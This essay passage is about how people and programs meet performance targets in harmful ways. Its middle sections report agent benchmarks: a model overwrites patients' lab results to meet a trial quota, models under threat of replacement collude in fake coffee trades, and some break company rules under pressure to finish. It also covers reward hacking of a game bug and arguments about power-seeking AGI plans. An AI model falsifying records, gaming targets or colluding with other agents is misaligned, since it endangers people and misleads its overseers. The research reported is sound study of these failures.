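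*Quality-diversity search* is better suited to simulators that are too complicated to write as a few equations. The analyst chooses features that distinguish plans, such as the number of operations and the number of referrals refused, and divides their possible values into a grid. The program places a few random plans in the grid. It then repeatedly picks a stored plan, alters it slightly, scores the new version and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring plan, the program stores the new version there, in place of any plan already there.

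After many rounds, the grid shows the best score found for each type of plan. If plans with no operations score as well as plans with 60, the target doesn't distinguish treating patients from turning them away. Like the hand-drawn grids in an earlier section, this grid covers only the features the analyst thought to include.

### Evolving tax schemes against auditors

A policy's rules may change in response to how people exploit them, and a search can include those changes too. Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, simulated American partnership tax and let tax schemes and audit rules evolve against each other.

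They tested whether the program could find a known scheme called iBOB. In their example, a Mr Jones controls a chain of partnerships, one of which owns a hotel worth $200. If that partnership sold the hotel, he would owe tax on a gain of $79, which is his $198 share of the price minus a *basis* of $119, roughly what the tax system treats as his cost. In the scheme, a family trust that he also controls first buys the stake in the partnership that owns the hotel, paying with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. A tax election then lets the trust raise the basis to $198, so there is no taxable gain when the hotel is sold.

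The search used a *genetic algorithm*, which works as follows:

1. The program creates 100 random schemes. Each is a list of whole numbers, which a set of grammar rules turns into transactions such as "the trust gives JonesCo a promissory note for a partnership share".
2. It also creates 100 audit sheets. Each sheet divides a fixed total of points among suspicious features, such as a sale between linked companies.
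3. The simulator rejects impossible transactions, carries out the rest and calculates the tax. It adds up the audit points that each scheme attracts, which represent its risk of an audit.
4. A scheme's score is the deductible loss it creates multiplied by one minus its audit risk. The audit sheets receive the same number with a minus sign, so they gain by catching profitable schemes. The program tests each scheme against half of the sheets, and each sheet against half of the schemes.
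5. The program picks two schemes at random and keeps the one with the higher score as a parent. It repeats this to choose further parents, and does the same with the audit sheets.
6. It makes new schemes and sheets by combining parts of two parents and changing a few numbers at random. It then returns to step 3, for 100 rounds in all.

In the first experiment, none of the audit features could detect iBOB. Simpler tricks spread first, especially exchanging the hotel for a promise of later payments, which are taxed only when they are made. More of the points on the audit sheets then went to those tricks, and iBOB became the dominant scheme. When Hemberg and colleagues added a feature that could detect iBOB, it no longer spread. A search like this can therefore show policymakers what people may turn to after a rule change, as well as what they could do now.

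The program found iBOB, a scheme Hemberg and colleagues already knew about, in only 34 of 100 runs. They expected more rounds to raise that share. Still, a search that finds no harmful solution is weak evidence that none exists.

The method also needs someone to turn the law into computer code. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes another simulation that exposed a loophole in formalised tax rules. It identifies the translation into code as the main bottleneck, because even the larger language models did not do it well enough. Bhattacharya's MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, which two of the original team supervised, used two language models instead, one to plan iBOB schemes and the other to act as the auditor.

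### Language models that read the rules

Language models can work directly from the text of a law. *Shelter Check*, a 2022 article by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed using AI to find ways of minimising tax so that Congress or the Treasury could close them. It also warned that the government could lose a large amount of tax revenue without noticing if accounting or law firms developed the technology first.

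Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested the idea by giving language models 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took experts at least nine hours to write up and check. None of the models could consistently produce workable strategies, but OpenAI's o1-preview produced one that appeared to be new. The researchers presented it to tax specialists that November in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*.

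The models were much worse at rejecting bad strategies. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail, then asked the models whether the result was at least legally arguable. An expert would have accepted none. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. None of the three called any altered strategy correct, but this is little evidence of good judgement, because the researchers had kept rewriting the altered steps until no model did.

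Developers have since replaced those models. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations that people had exploited, removed the later amendments and checked whether a model would find the gaps again.

Researchers gave a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rules and a score to maximise, without mentioning loopholes. The model wrote a plan, and a second model translated it into actions from a hidden list and calculated the result. Whenever a plan exploited a gap in the rules, the system added a rule to close it, so the next plan had to work differently. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring plans more likely.

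In one case the model played an airline passenger who earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. It suggested buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection, taking only hand luggage because checked bags would continue to the final stop. It also advised against linking such bookings to a frequent-flyer account. This plan used gaps that nine of the ten amendments in the test covered.

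Across the 32 systems, the trained model found 61 percent of the gaps that regulators later closed, and 91 percent of its strategies matched an amendment. Much of this success didn't depend on the training. The same model without training found 54 percent when given the same number of attempts in a single batch. In 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, the untrained model scored 61 percent and the trained model 52 percent. An analyst could therefore get many of the benefits by asking an ordinary model for plans many times and sorting the answers.

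News reports and policy documents had already described the historical loopholes, so the model may have reproduced some of them from its training data. That can't explain its success in the invented worlds, although the researchers based these worlds on familiar kinds of loophole. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. They say experts must check any suggested loophole before anyone acts on it.

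The model often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score under the same rules. When they later asked it to judge the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative, so an analyst shouldn't rely on a model to sort its own results.

Closing gaps one at a time did not eliminate them all. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the rule systems, the model kept finding more. Some later plans followed the wording of the new rules but worked the same way as the plans those rules were meant to stop.

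### Agents under pressure to hit a figure

Companies now also use language models as *agents*, which carry out ordinary jobs on a computer instead of only writing answers. An agent that is given a performance target is itself a responder. There have been several tests of whether agents will break rules or falsify records to meet such a target.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents in 40 workplace scenarios, and its results were later updated to include models from 2026. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but the database contained only 30 eligible patients. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. Without evidence, the model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results as possible data entry errors and overwrote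 all 25 with passing values. In a real trial, those patients could have been given a treatment that was unsafe for them.

Misconduct rates varied widely among the 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, while the rate was 21 percent for GPT-5.5, 44 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 percent for Grok 4.20. Newer versions had lower rates in five of the nine model families, but GPT's rate rose from 6 to 21 percent between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's from 40 to 63 percent between 4.1 and 4.20.

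Ignorance of the rules explains little of this misconduct, because when Li and colleagues later showed the models what they had done, most models judged the great majority of it unethical. Every scenario included a performance figure, so the study can't show how much of the misconduct those figures caused. Another limitation is that other language models did the scoring, without human checks.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, using newer models. Six agents run the farms, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents had to earn as much as they could, none of the tested models ever traded with the rival roaster. The researchers then told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, and that how they did so was up to them.

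GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, though neither would gain anything. Whether the trade went ahead depended on which model ran the other roaster. The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated swap.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, stock kept at purchase price | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
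|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A profit target didn't stop the swaps as long as the accounts valued stock at its purchase price. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000 and recorded almost all of that as profit. One agent then turned down real orders from shops because roasting coffee to fill them would have used up its expensive kilogram.

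When the researchers revalued stock at market prices, these inflated trades became rare. Instead, near the end of the run, the two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling speciality coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule allowed. In a separate test, the inflated trades ended when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, either forbidding fraud or warning of an audit. The agents then used legitimate methods such as selling below cost, which raises revenue but can still lose the firm money. Sugiura and colleagues ran each pairing only three times, so their results show that these schemes can happen but give only a rough idea of how often.

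Pressure to finish a job can have a similar effect even without a numerical target. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models tasks they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in a company document, the models broke it in 32 percent of runs. This rose to 44 percent when the researchers told them not to stop until the work was done and sent them back to work whenever they stopped early. Under that pressure, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90 percent.

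Almost all of these violations came after the agent had opened the relevant part of the document. When the user included the same rule in the request, the violation rate under pressure was only 8.5 percent. For these agents, at least, where a rule appeared mattered more than the pressure to finish.

Some failures under pressure are mistakes rather than shortcuts. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents planning trips met fewer of the user's requirements when the task became longer or their tools became less reliable. An analyst using agents to look for solutions has to separate mistakes like these from methods that helped to meet the target.

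The choice of model also affects what the analyst finds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated trade, so a test with that model in both roasters might never have shown that the revenue target could be met that way. A model that behaves well may be a poor guide to what less scrupulous responders could do.

### What a simulator leaves out

A search can find only what its simulator allows. The pandemic program could tighten, loosen or keep the rules, but it could not close testing centres or change how officials recorded a death. It could not have discovered relabelling, however capable it was. Hemberg and colleagues' grammar had five parties and a short list of assets, which was enough for iBOB because the researchers had included everything the scheme needs. Language models can suggest actions outside such a list, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment a plan earned points only for actions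 that the second model could match to the hidden list.

Analysts can reduce this problem by using the formula-based list from the earlier section to decide which actions to include in the simulator. If the list includes closing cases without treatment, the simulator must include that action too, or the search will make the target look safer than it is.

Programs also exploit mistakes in the simulator. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded programs for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some programs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level while the game carried on, which gave them a high score for doing nothing. No pilot could use that method. The usual remedy is to fix the bug and run the search again.

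It can be hard to tell such a bug from a real loophole. Recording a $7 kilogram of coffee at $12,000 in the accounts looks like a programming error, but the simulator was following a real accounting principle that firms record revenue when they deliver goods. Real firms have used circular trades to inflate their sales, and auditors routinely look for them. Before discarding a strange result, an analyst should ask someone who works with the real system whether it has the same loophole.

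## Predicting which way will be chosen

To predict what responders will do, an analyst has to estimate how likely they are to choose each solution on the list. The list for the fertility target has one line each for childcare grants and abortion bans, though few governments would find them equally attractive. The analyst also has to decide whether the number of harmful solutions is itself evidence that responders will choose a harmful one.

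### Counting plans

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI argue that the number of ways to meet a target matters. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and knowing only that it would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

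*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the AI researcher John Wentworth, illustrates the reasoning with the goal of curing cancer. Most conceivable plans fail. Most of those that work start by acquiring money, equipment or power, because these help with almost any hard task. Most of the many ways to acquire them conflict with what people value, because human values are complicated and only a very specific plan respects them all. On this argument, someone who asked a machine for plans might have to read far more than 100 to find a good one. The argument doesn't assume a malicious planner, because it is about which plans are possible, not how one is chosen.

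A reader's reply under the dialogue applies the same argument to two other tasks. The argument fails for beating a grandmaster at chess, since chess programs find winning moves without hurting anyone, but it looks sound for taking over the galaxy. Its structure alone therefore can't show where curing cancer falls between the two. Other readers answered that chess is safe only because programmers limit the program to chess moves. One suggested that a powerful planner without that limit might drug the grandmaster.

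In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges objects to this style of reasoning by comparing it to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that almost all possible proteins are useless and conclude that evolution could never have found a working one. But evolution modifies proteins that already work and keeps the improvements, so the number of useless proteins hardly matters. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and data that people produced. Gyges is writing about possible minds, and accepts that some would be dangerous, but the objection applies equally to plans.

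Both sides make a point that applies to policy. The counting argument is right that meeting a target is weak evidence that the method was harmless, because a target rules out only the methods that fail to move the number. An ambitious target can also rule out the harmless methods. The hospital in the previous section could have met a target of 50 cases through operations alone, but not its target of 100. An analyst could predict that much without knowing the managers' motives.

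As critics argue, people responding to a target don't choose at random from the list of ways to meet it. A hospital manager, for example, starts from last year's practice and changes part of it. The number of harmful ways on the list also depends on how finely the analyst divides it. Splitting "restricts contraception" into pills, condoms and sterilisation adds two harmful entries to the fertility table without making coercion any more likely.

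How likely people are to choose each solution can easily matter more than how many solutions are harmful. Suppose a target has one harmless solution and 99 harmful ones, and a responder is 1,000 times as likely to pick the harmless one as any particular harmful one. About 91 percent of responders will then pick the harmless one. Conversely, a single harmful solution can attract nearly everyone even when most solutions are harmless. Bensinger's version already gives more weight to short plans, but an analyst forecasting what people will do needs different weights.

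### What makes a solution attractive

As a first estimate, the appeal of a solution to a responder is

reward − cost − (chance of detection × penalty) − reluctance

Reluctance is the smallest gain for which the responder would break a professional norm or a personal scruple. The figures will be rough, but the analyst often needs only a ranking.

That ranking can change depending on how the reward rises with the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city pays a penny per rat's tail. Catching a wild rat costs 0.7 pence in time and traps. Raising a farmed rat costs only 0.2 pence, after an initial 300 pence for pens. Someone who delivers *n* tails gains 0.3*n* pence by catching and 0.8*n* − 300 pence by farming, so farming pays better only above 600 tails. If farmers face a one in ten chance of a 1,000-pence fine, the threshold rises to 800. If the city refuses to buy more than 500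 tails from anyone, farming never pays better, even without the fine. An uncapped payment per unit therefore favours methods with high start-up costs and low costs per unit.

The appeal of each way of meeting a target also changes over time. Under the NHS's flat payment of £33 per closed case, we would expect hospitals to delete duplicates first, because nobody complains about losing them. Once the duplicates run out, hospitals can earn the payment only through harder and riskier removals, so a scheme that looks harmless in its first three months may become harmful later.

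Reluctance varies most from one responder to the next. Some people would not farm rats for any sum, and in the simulated coffee trade, one model refused every inflated swap that others accepted. A forecast should therefore give the share of responders that will choose a solution, or list which ones will, instead of describing a typical responder who may not exist.

### Divided effort

Responders usually have several tasks, and a target can do harm just by changing how they divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens.

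In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker doesn't dislike all work and will put in a certain number of hours for the fixed sum alone, divided however the employer asks. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours for a fixed salary, and the head asks for 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on untested ones (curiosity, writing and discussion). The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. Each hour moved from untested to tested skills now earns the teacher more money and is no more tiring, so the teacher moves all 20. The bonus may also lead the teacher to work 45 hours instead of 40. If the value to pupils is the product of the hours spent on each kind of skill, it falls from 20 × 20 = 400 to 45 × 0 =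 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They offer this as a reason why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. Homeowners also want care and good advice, which are hard to write into a contract. Commercial clients can specify quality more precisely, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home renovation contracts may also omit these rewards because homeowners keep changing the design.

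The tasks don't always compete so completely. If we leave out measurement error, the general rule from their model is

best bonus per unit = value of a unit of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

If a unit of either kind of teaching is worth £10 and each extra unit of tested teaching displaces half a unit of untested teaching, the best bonus is £5. If untested teaching is worth £30 a unit, the best bonus is minus £5, so the school should discourage extra test preparation. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the bonus should be more than £10.

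These conclusions depend on people doing some useful work without a bonus. That is plausible for teachers and nurses, but nobody in Hanoi would have handed in rats' tails without payment. An analyst therefore has to ask what work responders already do without extra pay or measurement, and could stop doing.

The basic model predicts that responders will neglect unmeasured work, but they can also raise the measured figure artificially. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve the teacher's own performance rating. In two much larger cases, responders produced the thing officials were paying to get rid of, or killed people to pass them off as it.

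### Credits for destroying HFC-23

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by burning the gas instead of releasing it. Each credit stood for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and buyers in industrialised countries used credits to offset their own emissions. One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so

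credits = tonnes of refrigerant × share that becomes waste gas × share of that gas destroyed × 11,700

The scheme's designers wanted factories to destroy a larger share of their waste gas. But the factories also controlled how much refrigerant they made and how much waste gas each tonne produced. If waste gas amounts to 3 percent of output and the factory burns all of it, one tonne of refrigerant yields 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits.

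Buyers paid around $140,000 to have a tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, about 70 times what it cost to burn, according to River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, a campaigning article. That is about $12 a credit, so the 351 credits for each tonne of refrigerant were worth about $4,200, while burning the gas cost about $60. The refrigerant sold for well under $4,200 a tonne, so a factory could have given it away and still made money. Halving the waste would have cost the factory about $2,100 in lost credits per tonne of refrigerant.

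People could see the size of these profits early. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a December 2006 New York Times report on a planned incinerator in Quzhou, China, that would cost $5 million and earn about $500 million in credits. The scheme did limit how much production could earn credits, to discourage factories from making gas just to burn it.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used data from the registered projects to test whether those safeguards worked. Factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it than when they could. A report by an environmental campaign group (EIA, 2010) adds that several factories' refrigerant output matched the amount eligible for credits every year, whereas their output had been lower or had varied more before they could earn credits.

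Growing demand for refrigerant could explain a rise in output, but it is a poor explanation for output that stops at exactly the limit in the crediting rules year after year. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method, according to EIA. But Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: A comment*, judged Schneider's evidence compelling and concluded that the safeguards had failed. He also noted that Michael Wara had published doubts about these projects in 2007.

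Burning the extra gas kept it out of the air, so the damage came from the credits. If a factory would not otherwise have made the gas, destroying it offset nothing, and the buyer's emissions were a net addition. It is less certain that the scheme as a whole raised emissions, because cautious crediting rules gave no credits for some real reductions.

### Rewards for combat kills in Colombia

In Colombia, soldiers raised their count of guerrillas killed in combat by murdering civilians and dressing the bodies as guerrillas or planting weapons on them. Colombians call these murders "false positives". They happened before 2002 but became far more common after Álvaro Uribe won that year's presidential election and stepped up the war against two guerrilla armies. The goal was security, and the army's main proxy for it was the number of guerrillas killed.

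Soldiers who reported kills could earn leave, medals, money and promotion. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) describes a secret army directive of November 2005 that set payments for killing or capturing guerrillas. The money was in principle for civilian informants, but the directive didn't exclude soldiers, and some received it. The directive limited the number of payments for guerrilla leaders but not for the lower ranks. No superior had to authorise an operation in advance, and units could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. One soldier told a UN investigator, Philip Alston, that a kill earned 15 days' leave and that soldiers tried to earn it before important holidays.

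The soldiers typically chose people they knew were not guerrillas, such as homeless people, petty criminals and people with mental illnesses. Photographs later showed that some of the staging was careless, such as a victim wearing his boots on the wrong feet.

Acemoglu and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into faking kills. In the simplest case, where neither activity makes the other harder, the effort put into faking is

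career concern × steepness of the reward × ease of passing off a fake ÷ cost of faking

Career concern is how much the officer cares about being rewarded for results. Because the terms multiply, steep rewards and weak investigators together lead to much more faking than either alone. Steep rewards lead to little faking where investigators expose almost every fake, and weak investigators matter little where kills earn nothing.

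The economists tested this on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using records of killings that CINEP, a Jesuit research centre, had compiled from newspapers and local sources, especially the clergy. To measure how weak local justice was before the rewards began, they took complaints against judicial officials as a share of complaints against all public officials from 1995 to 1999. To measure career concern, they took the share of local brigades led by colonels, for whom promotion to general was the hardest career step. They then checked whether faked kills rose more in places with weaker justice and a larger share of colonel-led brigades while the rewards were in force, which they dated from 2003 to 2008.

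| Average deaths per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians presented as guerrillas | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real guerrillas and paramilitaries killed by the state | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

Murders of civilians rose about ninefold while deaths of real combatants fell. The murders increased more where the justice system was weaker and where colonels led more of the brigades. Deaths of real combatants did not increase more where the justice system was weaker, which is evidence against the idea that the civilians were accidental casualties of harder fighting.

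According to the estimates, murders would have been about 9.5 percent lower if every municipality had matched the lowest level of judicial complaints. Replacing every colonel with a general would have prevented about 6 percent of them. Neither change would have reduced deaths of real combatants by more than about 2 percent. These effects are small compared with a ninefold rise, but the method only compares municipalities with one another, so it leaves out any effect the rewards had on all of them at once.

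Acemoglu and colleagues caution that their estimates are not causal effects, because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. The result for weak justice is firmer than the result for colonels, which shrank by 30 to 50 percent when the economists allowed each municipality its own long-run trend. They also found no discernible improvement in security where colonels led more brigades.

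The murders fell sharply after 2008, when the press reported that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá. The government changed the reward rules, dismissed senior officers and set up a special investigation unit around the same time, so we can't tell from the fall which of these mattered most.

CINEP's cautious records list 1,513 victims from 1988 to 2011. Colombia's peace tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, has now documented 7,961 named victims from 1990 to 2016, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). The tribunal's count was 6,402 in 2021, and it has warned of a possible 21,000 further cases whose victims are still unidentified, according to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026). It has established the circumstances of 2,702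 killings from 2002 to 2008, including 856 in 2007, the worst year.

In November 2026 the tribunal identified ten retired generals as among those most responsible for the spread of the murders between 2005 and 2008. It called on seven to acknowledge responsibility and referred the other three, including the former army chief Mario Montoya, to its prosecutors because they had repeatedly said they would not. The tribunal has already sentenced lower-ranking commanders. In October it ordered six years and three months' detention for a retired colonel (Radio Santa Fe, *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar*, 2026). In November it gave five former commanders restorative penalties for crimes with 35 victims (Europa Press, *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia*, 2026).

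The tribunal traced the early murders to several causes, including collusion with paramilitaries, hostility towards supposed guerrilla sympathisers and pressure for results. It found that a de facto policy of treating combat kills as the main sign of success took hold between 2005 and 2008, as the murders spread nationwide. This fits the economists' account of the rewards, but the contrast between colonels and generals is only a partial explanation, because generals higher up the army may have created the pressure for kills that ambitious colonels responded to.

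### What an analyst could have known

Much of what made these two solutions attractive was known, or could have been, before responders chose them:

| | HFC-23 credits | Combat kills |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the count | The factory makes the gas it earns credits for destroying | The unit that claims a kill also reports how it happened |
| Reward | The waste earns more than the product | Leave, money and promotion, with no limit on payments for low-ranking guerrillas |
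| Cost of the harmful solution | A factory only has to make more refrigerant or leave its process wasteful | Unarmed civilians are easier to find and kill than guerrillas |
| Detection | The rules allow extra output up to a limit | Investigators are weak in many areas, and commanders need not approve operations in advance |
| Norms | Few, since running a factory at full output is normal | Strong, but soldiers had already faked kills this way |

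An analyst could have filled in the HFC-23 column from the chemistry, the crediting rules and a guess at the price of a credit. Colombia's directive was secret, but the officials who wrote it could have done the same for their policy. They also had a precedent from Vietnam, where the US military measured success by body counts, officers needed high counts for promotion, and soldiers counted dead civilians as enemy fighters.

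The first row relates to a rule that Acemoglu and colleagues quote from the economist Canice Prendergast, which advises against performance pay where the same person diagnoses and cures a problem. Both schemes broke that rule, as does any target whose responders can create new cases and then be rewarded for dealing with them.

Norms are the easiest of the weights to misjudge. Colonel Borja, who admitted to 57 of the Colombian murders, said in his confession that the army forced out or moved people who didn't meet a quota of kills. Such a system leaves behind the responders most willing to murder. An analyst who had struck murder off the list, expecting soldiers to refuse, would have missed this effect. When a general took over the brigade, he investigated Borja's unit and dismissed him, and the brigade's reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60. Before relying on professional norms, an analyst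 should ask what happens to a responder who misses the target honestly.

The table was compiled with hindsight. Researchers tend to study targets that went badly, and nobody has counted how many other targets had the same features and caused no trouble. These features are a good reason to investigate a harmful solution first, but they don't show how likely people are to choose it.

A forecast should be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. For HFC-23, an analyst could have predicted that factories would raise output to the amount eligible for credits and stop there. For Colombia, an analyst could have predicted that reported kills of low-ranking guerrillas would rise fastest under officers seeking promotion, in places where nobody was likely to investigate.

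## Weighing the harm against the good a target does

An analyst may predict that some hospitals will meet a waiting-time target by removing patients who still need care from the waiting list. That prediction alone doesn't justify rejecting the target, which may also lead hospitals to treat thousands of people sooner. Critics have predicted that almost every reform would backfire, as the economist Albert Hirschman observed, so the analyst needs a way to tell when the harm outweighs the good.

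The right comparison is between the policy with the target and what would probably happen otherwise. Something would usually change even without the target. A government that drops a target might spend the same money without one, only publish waiting times, or adopt another target with its own loopholes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A region sets a maximum wait of six months for surgery. Without the target, it would probably have the same budget. Each month cut from one patient's wait counts as one point, and each patient who loses a needed operation counts as minus 20 points.

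| Effect in one year | Who bears it | Points each | Few wrongful removals | Many wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals treat people sooner (real improvement) | Patients with long waits | +3 | 1,000 people: +3,000 | 1,000 people: +3,000 |
| Hospitals close duplicate cases (relabelling) | Nobody | 0 | 400 cases: 0 | 400 cases: 0 |
| Hospitals remove people who still need surgery (harm) | Patients who missed a letter | −20 | 50 people: −1,000 | 150 people: −3,000 |
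| Hospitals delay follow-up appointments (harm) | Existing patients | −2 | 200 people: −400 | 200 people: −400 |
| Staff spend time on checks and reports | Taxpayers | | −300 | −300 |
| Total | | | **+1,300** | **−700** |

The target is worth keeping despite the gaming if there are 50 wrongful removals, but above 115 it does more harm than good. The official figures would not show this net harm, because hospitals would report clearing 1,450 long waits in the first case and 1,550 in the second.

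Comparing the target with a different alternative can also reverse the verdict. If the budget alone would have led hospitals to treat 450 of the 1,000 people just as soon, the target led to earlier treatment for only 550 of them, and the first total falls to −50.

The points are value judgements. Someone who put the loss of an operation at 50 points would reject the target even with few wrongful removals. The total also hides that 50 people lose a great deal so that 1,000 can each gain a little. The analyst should therefore show the proposer the separate lines as well as the total.

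### English and Scottish hospitals in the 2000s

Researchers need a place that didn't have the target, for comparison, to fill in the first line of such a table for a real target. Nobody has such a place in the current dispute over England's waiting list. An earlier set of English targets is easier to judge because Scotland did not adopt them.

The UK government handed control of Scotland's health service to a new Scottish administration in 1999. The next year, the UK government announced maximum waits for hospital admission in England, counted from when a specialist put the patient on the list. The limit was 18 months in March 2001 and fell in steps to six months by December 2005. Officials published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had a 12-month guarantee, but its government didn't publish waits for each hospital or penalise managers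 in the same way.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) measured how waits in England changed between the late 1990s and 2000 to 2004, then subtracted the change in Scotland. The difference is the effect of the English policy if waits in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. The wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits became about a day longer.

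Much of this gap opened because Scottish waits grew. The published estimates imply that the one-in-ten wait fell by roughly 21 days in England and rose by roughly 34 in Scotland. The size of the benefit therefore depends on whether English waits would also have grown without the target. That is plausible, since trends in Wales and Northern Ireland resembled Scotland's. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) found that the English regime also cut waits relative to Wales. The estimated benefit grew slightly when Propper and colleagues allowed for health spending, so extra money doesn't explain the result.

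An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), found that the policy reduced the number of people waiting over six months by about 20 percent and the number waiting over a year by nearly 60 percent. The researchers point out that they compared strictly enforced targets with weak ones, rather than with having no targets.

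The 2008 paper also looked for harm in the places where it seemed most likely:

| Possible harm | Result in England, relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Hospitals treat fewer people or keep them off the list | Admissions rose 11 percent and additions to the list 8 percent |
| Hospitals neglect emergencies or send patients home early | No significant change in emergency admissions or length of stay |
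| Urgent patients wait behind those close to the limit | Unclear, because the two countries were already diverging before the policy |
| Patients are sicker by the time they get a bed | No sign that the policy increased complications |
| More patients die within 30 days of admission | Deaths fell by 0.33 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points after heart attacks |

Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals manipulated their lists. They measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of patients on its list who would exceed the waiting limit unless treated within three months. In an average hospital, each extra percentage point went with about 40 more admissions a quarter, but also 14 more removals from the list and 8 more suspensions, which stopped the count of a patient's waiting time.

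Some of these removals were probably legitimate, and the researchers found no sign that the extra removals and suspensions harmed patients overall. But they acknowledge that their health measures cover only people whom hospitals treated. The measures would therefore all miss the harm an analyst would most want to count, which is harm to people a hospital wrongly removed and never treated.

### Gaming under the same targets

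In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) used inspections, audits and surveys to study the same regime, which they called "targets and terror". They found large reported improvements and many ways organisations had produced them.

From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only about 40 percent. After the target became a key part of their published ratings in 2002–03, even the worst reached nearly 70 percent.

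Inspectors then found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines gradually as response time increases. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 percent.

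Other responses to the target moved the delay to different patients. Some services allegedly moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer. Patients not in immediate need had no target, and some waited several hours, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Officials later changed the limit for the most serious calls to seven minutes and counted the time until the right vehicle arrived.

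Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which may have delayed those ambulances' response to other emergencies. Hospitals also cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance.

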